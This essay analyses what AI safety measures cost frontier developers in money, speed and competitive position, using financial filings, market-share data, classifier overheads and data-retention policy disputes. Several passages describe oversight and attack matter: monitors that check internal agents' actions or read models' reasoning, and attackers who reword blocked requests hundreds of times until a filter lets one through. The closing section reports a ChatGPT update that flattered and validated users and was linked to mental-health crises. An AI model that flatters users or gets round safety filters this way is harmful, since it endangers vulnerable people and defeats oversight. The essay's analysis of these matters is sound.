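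Open-weight models add to the competitive pressure. Goldstein and Salib estimate that they are about six months behind the frontier, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind. Open-weight models have had a large effect on usage. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US labs handled only 23% of OpenRouter's tokens.

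Although their share of tokens fell, the four labs' usage was still rising in absolute terms, so open models grew largely by taking on new work. Token shares also understate how much money the expensive models bring in. If prices had stayed at their 2025 averages and open models had handled all the other traffic, the four labs would still have received about 70% of the spending.

### Evidence of slack

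The best evidence on profits is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 and updated a week later. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). Computing and infrastructure took 55% of revenue, down from 201%. The company's operating loss was $693 million, about 4% of revenue.

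The second quarter on its own was profitable, with operating income of $974 million. In the third quarter Anthropic returned to a loss, but a much smaller one than OpenAI's:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% (second quarter: 19%) | −109% (second quarter: −150%) |

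The Anthropic figures come from its updated filing, as reported by The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), and the OpenAI figures come from Jin, who drew on investor documents. The adjusted margins leave out some costs, such as pay in shares. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's revenue lead and makes its adjusted margin look smaller, because the same profit is divided by more revenue.

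Extra safety spending equal to 5% of revenue would have cost Anthropic about $850 million in the third quarter. It would have cut the company's adjusted margin from 15% to 10% and raised its operating loss from $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion. That is a noticeable cost, but Anthropic has more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments and could sustain it for many years if nothing else changed. OpenAI has no operating profit, so its ability to spend more on safety depends on how long investors keep funding its losses.

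Anthropic's customers have also been loyal so far. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, so for every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same customers now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over a similar period, so perhaps two thirds of it comes from customers Anthropic already had. This doesn't show that customers are locked in, because a company that multiplied its spending on Claude by nine may have increased its spending on a rival even more.

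Anthropic does not depend on any single buyer. Financial Express (2026) reports that its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that none provided more than 10%. But around 80% of its first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, most of whom are free to use less.

Limited capacity probably protects Anthropic as well. In its updated filing, the company describes a persistent shortage of computing power that keeps it from meeting customer demand. It blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. A seller that can't meet demand can lose some customers without losing revenue, because others are waiting.

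This protection is weaker if rivals have spare chips, because they can take the customers Anthropic turns away. OpenAI's price cuts suggest that it wanted more business than it had. A shortage also makes some safety measures more expensive, because Anthropic can't use the chips that monitor its models to serve paying customers.

The updated filing also lists $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to its suppliers, nearly all for computing. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), $69.8 billion of this falls due within 12 months of the end of September. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than these payments alone. Its 15% margin would disappear, so its slack depends on continued growth.

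Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. If model quality was the main cause, a few months of disappointing models hurt Anthropic more than a 5% price difference probably would have.

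### Market shares and concentration

The newest full set of shares for business customers covers 2025. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives Anthropic 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, which leaves 12% for everyone else. (The figures match those published by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.) The HHI for the three leaders is

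40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% adds almost nothing to the HHI if many small firms share it, and 12² = 144 if one firm has it all, so the HHI lies between 2,770 and about 2,910. A market of three or four equal firms would have roughly the same HHI. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

In 2023 OpenAI had 50% of the market, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. The HHI was then somewhere between 2,700 and 3,650, depending on how the rest of the market was divided. Concentration may therefore have changed little even though Anthropic overtook OpenAI. OpenAI's share was about four times Anthropic's in 2023 and about two thirds of it in 2025, so the ratio halved roughly every nine months. In the previous section's model, a cost gap of 9% would produce this rate of change if *b* were 10.

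Price probably had little to do with Anthropic's gain in customers. Anthropic won them largely through its coding tools, at a time when closed-model prices barely moved. Business customers can evidently leave a leader quickly when a rival has a better product, which should worry a cautious developer whose safety measures make its models less useful or delay their release.

This is surprising because *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* also found that only 11% of companies' teams changed provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Companies probably add a second provider without dropping the first, then give most of their new work to whichever is better. In a fast-growing market, a developer can lose its lead this way while keeping almost all its customers.

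The HHI depends heavily on how the market is defined. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives an HHI of 2,086 for the whole market in running models for customers, down from 4,558 three years earlier. Demirer and colleagues calculated it for separate uses on OpenRouter and got 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation. Different models are popular for different uses, and no company dominates all of them.

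### Will the market concentrate further?

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market with a single leader, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they reported that by November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4 and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They considered this close to Bertrand competition. xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding.

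They still expected pressure towards concentration. Training a model is a fixed cost, so a developer with more customers pays less per customer. One model can also draft contracts, write code and plan holidays, which spreads the cost over more customers. Spending on computing power for the largest training runs had roughly tripled every year, and few companies can keep that up. Researchers prefer to work at companies that have the chips, and big technology companies own data that others can't get.

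Fierce price competition can reduce the number of firms. If prices fall to the cost of running a model, nothing is left to pay for training the next one, and firms without other funding have to stop training new models.

Goldstein and Salib disagree with the stronger claim that AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Formally, if *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing quantity *Q*, one firm is cheaper when

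*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Railways were the classic example of a natural monopoly, since nobody needs two tracks along the same route. Goldstein and Salib argue that fixed costs in AI are small relative to the market. They roughly estimate that a model with a $1 billion training run and $5 billion of running costs earns more than $10 billion in revenue, which leaves room for several firms.

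They also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, and each further improvement at the frontier takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a model that is nearly as good costs far less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and it clearly outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. The $5 million excludes the research that made the cheap training run possible. They doubt that AI will work like social media, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Developers now improve their models largely by training them on tasks in virtual environments, which engineers can build without a large user base.

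I think both sides can be right, because matching an existing frontier model can get cheaper while staying at the frontier gets more expensive. If training costs for a given quality halve every eight months, matching today's best model will cost an eighth as much in two years. If spending on the largest training runs triples every year, the best model at that time will cost about nine times as much as today's.

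The record of new entrants fits this. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open models on OpenRouter by December 2025, up sharply over two years, while the number of developers of closed models stayed at ten from April onwards. Goldstein and Salib therefore make a good case that customers will have plenty of cheap alternatives, but a weaker one that many companies will compete at the very top, which is where the argument about safety costs mostly applies.

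Suppliers could also distort competition. Anthropic made 48% of its first-half sales through the cloud marketplaces of companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also develop their own models. The OECD warns that companies that own both the infrastructure and the models can favour their own products. A cautious developer could lose market share this way even if its customers were satisfied.

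### Competition by segment

Companies compete hardest on quality in coding and other business uses. A better product can change the ranking of companies within two years, and each release gives customers a reason to reconsider. Price matters less, at least for demanding work. Programmers on OpenRouter used more capable models than any other group, and programming was among the uses where customers paid the most. A safety measure whose only effect was a financial cost of a few percent would probably do a company little competitive harm, but one that made its model worse at coding or delayed it by three months could do a lot.

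There is some competition on price, however. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap coding model that displaced Anthropic's models as the most popular choice for programming on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers are mostly start-ups and app developers, who are probably more sensitive to price than large companies.

The evidence on consumers is thinner. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI, but that figure includes businesses and is far out of date. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies about 1.2 billion users in all. Since most people pay nothing, a rival can't undercut the price and has to offer a better assistant or make its own the default on a phone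 or in a search engine. Saved conversations also give people a reason to stay with the assistant they already use.

Small costs add up in this segment because a developer pays them for every user but charges only a few of them. A safety check that cost one cent per user per week would cost OpenAI about $600 million a year. Users would be unlikely to leave ChatGPT over a check they would never see, but OpenAI would have to cover the cost from subscriptions, advertising or investors.

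The low-cost segment is closest to Bertrand competition. Some open models have more than 20 hosts each, and their prices change often. Prices still vary widely between hosts, partly because some are faster. A host that paid 5% more for safety than its competitors could lose customers quickly. The same goes for the cheap models that frontier developers sell, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two other models in its range. But if the four leading US labs earn about 70% of the spending on OpenRouter, as estimated above, they could afford to lose some of their low-cost business.

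## What safety measures cost a developer

A safety cost equal to 5% of revenue can do a developer little or great competitive harm, depending on which part of the business it affects. Some costs, such as safety research and pre-release testing, stay fixed whether the developer has a thousand customers or a million. Others, such as running a filter on each request and reply, rise with every query. Precautions can also make a model less useful or delay its release by weeks.

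A safety measure that adds to the cost of each query raises the lowest price at which the developer can sell without losing money, so a rival that skips the measure can undercut the developer immediately. A fixed cost doesn't change what one more customer costs to serve, but it uses up money and chips that could have gone into better models, and rivals benefit only when their next model comes out. A measure that makes a model less useful drives away customers who compare models on their own work, and one that delays a release can make the developer lose its lead.

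### Research, testing and staff

Testing is cheap by the industry's standards. According to Strange Loop Canon, the estimate that safety rules add 1–2% to training costs comes from comparing around $25 million for internal testing with $25 billion for training runs, but $25 million is only 0.1% of $25 billion.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its use of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carries out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classified work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its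 AI R&D work* notes that compute is also an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on human expertise.

The 6% is a modest expense. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing of all kinds in the first half of 2026, so if the sample week was typical, safety research used compute worth at most 3.3% of revenue (0.06 × 55%).

The same share can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose that each developer's research compute triples every year, roughly as spending on the largest training runs has. A developer that gives 6% to safety has 94% left for capability, so it trails a rival that gives nothing by ln(1/0.94) / ln 3 years, or about three weeks. At 20%, the lag is about eleven weeks. The lag stays constant as long as the share does. It would widen if each discovery sped up the next one, and shrink if some safety research also improved the models.

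In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a new team working on the control of AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never fulfilled the pledge. The magazine's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that the company was declining its requests for compute. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage stymied its more ambitious ideas.

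OpenAI's 2026 figure is also roughly 20%, but it is a share of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a trained model). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the system, which reads models' reasoning and tracks their internal state. It covers all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools, and all inference with the newer Astra model. OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute the monitored inference uses. If it were half of the compute used for research, monitoring would add another 10% to research compute.

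A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers. It therefore affects competition like a fixed cost, even though it grows with use. It reduces the chips available for research but doesn't change the price of a query.

Staff numbers are less certain, because the labs don't publish them. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson in Mint, gives an estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but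 none of the three gave its own figure.

Pay is probably the smaller part of the cost of the current move of Anthropic employees to safety work. If 150 engineers earned $2 million each (an invented figure), their pay would total $300 million a year, less than half a percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. But many of the employees being moved would otherwise be building the next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first to move came mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, and that the next group includes senior technical team leaders.

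### Costs per query

Take a developer that charges $1 for some quantity of tokens and spends 55 cents running the model to produce them. Its gross profit, the price minus the running cost, is 45 cents. A new safety filter raises the running cost by 5%, or 2.75 cents. If the developer has enough pricing power to keep its price and its customers, its gross profit falls by 2.75/45, or about 6%. In general, if running costs are a share *r* of the price and rise by a fraction *x*, the loss is

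*x* × *r* / (1 − *r*) = 0.05 × 0.55 / 0.45 ≈ 0.061

Raising the price recovers little of the lost profit. Suppose $1 was the most profitable price before the filter, which at this margin implies that a 1% price rise loses about 2.2% of sales. The developer's best response to the filter is then to charge $1.05 and sell about 10% less, which cuts its gross profit by 5.8% instead of 6.1%.

If sellers offered identical products, Bertrand competition would push the price towards 55 cents. A seller using the same filter would need 57.75 cents and could lose every sale.

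The 55% is Anthropic's total compute spending as a share of revenue, which includes training, so it overstates the cost of running its models. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. If inference was still two fifths of compute spending in early 2026, it equaled about 22% of revenue, and a 5% rise in inference cost would have cut gross profit by 1.4%. Inference has probably become a larger share of compute spending as sales have grown, so the true figure is probably between 1.4% and 6%.

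Real filters have added more than 5% to running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, tested classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, and found that they added 23.7% to the compute needed for inference. The researchers had already saved money by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they assumed an efficient set-up that reuses text the system has already processed. By the formula above, a 23.7% rise would take 29% of gross profit if running costs were 55% of the price, and about 7% if they were 22%. Only a developer with very comfortable margins would accept a 29% loss of gross profit for long.

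The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), is cheaper because it checks in two stages. A linear probe, a very simple test of the model's internal activity, screens the traffic, and a more expensive combination of classifiers handles the second stage. Of the four systems that the researchers compared, this one used compute most efficiently and was also the hardest to get past. To see why two stages save so much, suppose the probe costs 1% of the model's compute and passes on 5% of exchanges to a second stage that costs 24%. The total is 1% + 0.05 × 24% = 2.2%, less than a tenth of the 2025 overhead. (These are invented numbers, and the saving depends on how few harmless exchanges the probe passes on.)

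### Lost usefulness

Refusals seem rare on average. The 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

A developer can also send a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, and it tells the user when this happens. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the filter would sometimes catch harmless requests. If customers valued those sessions 20% less, the average loss in value across all sessions would be below 1%.

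The average loss of usefulness from a safety filter is misleading because the loss falls on a few customers. A security engineer may trigger the filter every day, while a novelist may never trigger it. Anthropic reduced this problem by offering selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. This recovers some of the usefulness but requires someone to vet the partners.

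The release also had a drawback that capability tests don't measure. Anthropic now keeps all prompts and replies for 30 days to detect misuse, even for customers whose agreements say it will keep nothing. Those customers have to accept this or do without the model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse, since the developer can't switch the ability back on for a trusted customer. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. That cut the model's gain over its predecessor, which scored 33%, by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. Moonshot has less choice than Anthropic because it publishes its models' weights, and anyone who runs a model on their own computers can remove a separate filter.

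Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of choices that Amodei offers as evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. They include filtering biology requests very aggressively and not selling to companies based in China, which means giving up those customers entirely. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices came at substantial cost to Anthropic, but adds that other considerations forced several of them.

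### Delay

A delay costs a developer little while it lasts, because the developer keeps selling its existing models. The larger loss comes later, when the new model would have been winning customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If all that growth depended on new models, and a six-week delay pushed the whole revenue curve back by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay (1 − 1.47^(−6/13), with 13 weeks to a quarter).

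That is an upper limit, because much of the growth comes from additional chips and from customers finding more uses for existing models. But even a quarter of it, about 4% of revenue, would be more than Anthropic spends on compute for safety research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei referring to "costly delays" in launching models, so the company evidently thinks delays cost it something.

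A delay also sets a developer back further as research speeds up. Rodriguez (2026) argues that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead, but a competitor whose AI could do all the work of AI research might make several months' progress in that time. WPXI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic is already improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

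This makes short internal delays more important than they look. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. If it finished a better model every two months, its researchers would be without the best one almost a quarter of the time.

A developer can still make some use of a pause. During its pause, for example, OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

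### When every developer pays

If a law required every seller to use the filter from the example above, sellers of identical models would all have running costs of 57.75 cents, and the price would settle near that level instead of 55 cents. Customers would pay for the filter, and no seller would lose sales to another because of it. If total usage fell by 1% for each 1% rise in price, each seller would sell about 5% less, a small loss in a market growing this fast.

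If all rivals bear the same cost, the cost gap *d* in the earlier growth formula is zero, so it doesn't matter how quickly customers respond to price. The same reasoning applies to lost compute and time. If every developer gave 20% of its research compute to safety, they would all reach each level of capability about eleven weeks later, in the same order. A compulsory 60-day wait would also leave the order unchanged, except for developers the law doesn't cover.

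Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small developers than for large ones. Testing that costs $25 million would take about 0.04% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. The Chinese developer MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the same testing would have taken nearly half of it. A cost per query is easier for a small developer to bear because it grows with sales.

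Some safety costs can become common across the industry without a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt safety techniques once one company has published them. Rivals then don't have to repeat the research, but if the technique is a filter, they still have to pay to run it on every query. A rival that doesn't want to pay can ignore the technique, or wait until somebody makes it cheaper.

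### Friction, and safety that improves the product

Strange Loop Canon argues that the spending figures above miss most of the cost, because safety work can't be separated from everything else a company does. Coordinating evaluators and compliance staff makes the company slower to try things out. The essay's example is Facebook's legal department, which has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but strains the business far more than its 2.5% share of staff suggests.

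A small delay in the wrong place can add up to a large loss of time. Suppose a team needs ten days for each experiment, and a new safety review adds a day of waiting. The reviewers may cost almost nothing, but the team now completes only ten experiments in the time it used to need for eleven. It loses about 33 days a year, not much less than the six weeks that Amodei called substantial, and this loss doesn't appear in the accounts.

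Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents gives some idea of how much safety checks slow a developer's work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and a monitor checked every action before it went ahead, usually within seconds. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If each check delayed an agent by two seconds, waiting would take up about 2.5% of the agents' time. The monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month, and about 50 cases a week went to human reviewers.

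Other safety measures interrupt work more. At OpenAI, a training or testing run stops if staff can't clear a safety alert within 30 minutes, so a false alarm that isn't cleared in time could leave a lot of expensive hardware idle. Mowshowitz thinks giving outside evaluators the same access as employees has proved "expensive and annoying" because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

The counted costs are therefore a minimum. But the essay doesn't show that friction outweighs them in AI, and it concedes that Facebook presumably finds its lawyers worth the slowdown. METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, which suggests that friction hasn't been crippling there. METR attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, though, and Anthropic might have moved even faster without the checks.

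Estimates of safety costs can also be too high when they include work that a developer would have done anyway, a point Strange Loop Canon makes too. A model that invents facts or flatters its users is a bad product, and fixing it is ordinary engineering, whatever the company calls it. According to Mathur, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but any company with secrets worth billions of dollars would want to do the same.

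Anthropic counts work that helps safety and capability equally as capability work, so its 6% figure understates how much research contributes to safety. The figure is a better estimate for questions of competition, however, because it leaves out the research that would be least costly to keep. Biology filters are external safety and bring no capability gain to offset their cost, so a developer that pays for one alone has to absorb nearly all of it.

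## How customers respond to safety measures

Customers can offset the cost of a safety measure by paying more for the product, or add to it by leaving. Their response depends mostly on whether the measure provides private safety, such as reliability and confidentiality, or external safety.

Suppose an agent costs a company $10 a task and makes a mistake in one task out of 50. If each mistake costs $200 to fix, mistakes add an average of $4 a task. A developer that halves the error rate saves the company $2 a task, so it can charge up to $12. Now suppose that one task in a million helps a criminal do $10 million of damage to other people. Halving that risk is worth $5 a task to the public, but the company buying the agent would pay nothing for it. The company might prefer the riskier agent if the precaution slowed its work, much as some car owners seek out garages with lenient emissions tests.

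### Tsoy's model of a supply chain

Most businesses use frontier models through products that other firms have built on them. Tsoy models a market in which a provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to build customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

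The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over the fee for using the model, and adds safety training with its own data. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell, which determines prices. An agency's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *k* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for travel bookings than the agency's own. β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows, *b* measures how much accidents cost the agency, and *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

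An agency adds data until the last piece saves only as much as it costs. If each piece costs λ, and *A* is the amount of profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, it stops when its total, including what the provider supplied, reaches

*k*ₘ = (β × *b* × *A* / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Competition affects safety through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than a cartel would.

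By Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β is 1, each agency's incentive to cut its costs is 2.3 times the cartel's. Each agency then ends up with about 50% more safety data.

But adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. With five agencies instead of two, each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. In the same example, each also has about 17% less safety data.

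The provider profits from safety only through its fees. If both sides bargain equally well, a flat subscription lets the provider keep half of what its safety work saves the agencies. A fee per token lets it keep about 43% in the five-agency example, because the fee also discourages the agencies from selling more. The provider therefore invests less in safety than would maximise the supply chain's total profit. The agencies would gain if they all paid it to do more, but each one bargains alone. Frontier developers are in the provider's position, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage-based fees.

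Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful. Still, the formula has an implication for external safety. If an accident hurts only strangers who can't sue or complain effectively, *b* is zero, so *k*ₘ is zero and no agency spends anything, however strong the competition. A fine for accidents would raise *b* again. Because the main version of the model has only one provider, it can't show whether a careful provider would lose customers to a careless one.

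### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some safety measures protect outsiders by taking away something customers value. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days. This changed nothing for consumers, whose data Anthropic already kept, but it overrode the agreements of organisations that had negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer stores none of this data.

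Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker can reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). A developer that keeps records can notice the many failures and close the account. Anthropic also wanted to catch thieves using customers' stolen passwords, which protects the customers.

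Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, declined to test the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* describes limits set by other large companies. Nvidia kept Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own models for proprietary projects. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software.

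These customers mostly stayed with Anthropic but used Claude for fewer purposes. Two security consultants quoted in the same article expected the complaints to fade as customers got used to the rule. One of them, Steven Swift, expected every new model to come with a similar requirement, which would have put the same burden on Anthropic's competitors.

OpenAI instead promised in August that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero data retention. It also previewed a system that would look for misuse across many requests and report only a label for the type of activity. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report the same month that customers used to zero retention would dislike its retention rule, and that the company might suffer commercially unless competitors adopted the same policy.

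At the start of September, Anthropic announced a replacement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. OpenAI's announcement came only a day before Bloomberg reported Anthropic's change, so Anthropic must have started work on the change earlier. Customers' complaints probably mattered more than OpenAI's offer, although the prospect of losing customers to OpenAI may have made the complaints more persuasive.

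Under the new system, a customer can keep the 30 days of records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software still scans the records for signs of serious misuse, but the warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the records. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could keep prompts and replies on their own servers by late November. For everyone else, the default is still 30 days of storage on Anthropic's systems, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

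Anthropic gave up some safety. Warning a customer such as a bank works well when a thief is using its password, but achieves little when the customer itself is misusing the model. Eligible customers can also use Fable with no data retention while they wait for the new system. Real-time filters still check their requests, but Anthropic argued in June that checking each request separately isn't enough.

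Even so, Anthropic kept most of the monitoring, and within three months it had found a version that customers disliked less. This possibility is often missing from the selection argument, in which a developer either accepts the commercial cost of a safety measure or drops it. Some customers praised the redesigned safeguards, and one said they allowed the firm to use AI in parts of the business where it couldn't before. Anthropic published that comment itself, so it isn't neutral evidence, but it describes a plausible way for a safeguard to bring in sales.

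Anthropic responded faster to another complaint about Fable 5. It had been quietly downgrading certain requests to the model, and it changed this practice within two days of the release, Fortune (2026) reported. This objection was much easier to meet than the one about stored data, because telling customers about a safeguard requires little of a developer.

### What the rule cost in sales

Anthropic discusses the retention problem in its prospectus, and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons the company's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

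The retention rule can't explain most of that slowdown. If growth had stayed at 144%, Anthropic would have taken in about $28 billion in the third quarter instead of $17 billion. The rule affected only organisations with zero-retention agreements, and they could keep using older Claude models under their existing terms. If those organisations provided a fifth of revenue and would have spent a quarter more with access to Fable under those terms (both figures are invented), Anthropic would have lost about $850 million. That is 5% of its revenue for the quarter, or only about 7 percentage points of growth.

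Pricing also changed in the same months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that new model pricing and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without these changes, revenue would have grown by about 52%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic also cut by 75% the price of reusing text that Claude has already processed. Any rise in sales after that could be due to the lower price, the better model or the softer retention rule.

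The US government also forced Fable 5 off the market from 12 June to 1 July. The lost sales lowered the second-quarter total and, if anything, made third-quarter growth look higher. But some customers may have set up a second supplier during the outage and kept using it. Fable had been on sale for only three days before that, so there was almost no earlier sales record to compare with later months.

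Anthropic can also lose customers by enforcing safety rules. In its updated filing, Anthropic said that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue, and warned that stricter enforcement could affect growth. At the third-quarter pace, cutting them all off would cost between $850 million and $1.2 billion a quarter, more than the company appears to spend on compute for safety research. Some of the violations may have little to do with danger, since commercial terms can cover matters such as reselling access. But a rival with looser rules could pick up much of the lost business.

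### When users prefer the less safe product

A chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with everything can harm them, but OpenAI's experience suggests that users often don't reward efforts to avoid that harm. The simple account predicts that they will, because protecting users from harm is private safety.

In spring 2025, OpenAI compared several candidate updates to ChatGPT, according to the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, November 2025). Users preferred one update and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought something about it was off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The update was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT,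 including three who died.

OpenAI then made its models less inclined to validate whatever users told them. Some users complained that the newer chatbot was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that users would soon be able to choose a personality closer to that of the older model they had liked.

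This is probably the clearest case of customers pushing a frontier developer away from a safety measure. It doesn't show how many users left because of the measure, since rivals were also improving, and a company that wants 5% more users may still be growing. ChatGPT has grown from about 800 million weekly users that October to about 1.2 billion now. But OpenAI had partly accommodated the complaints by October, so the growth doesn't show that the safer version wouldn't have lost users.

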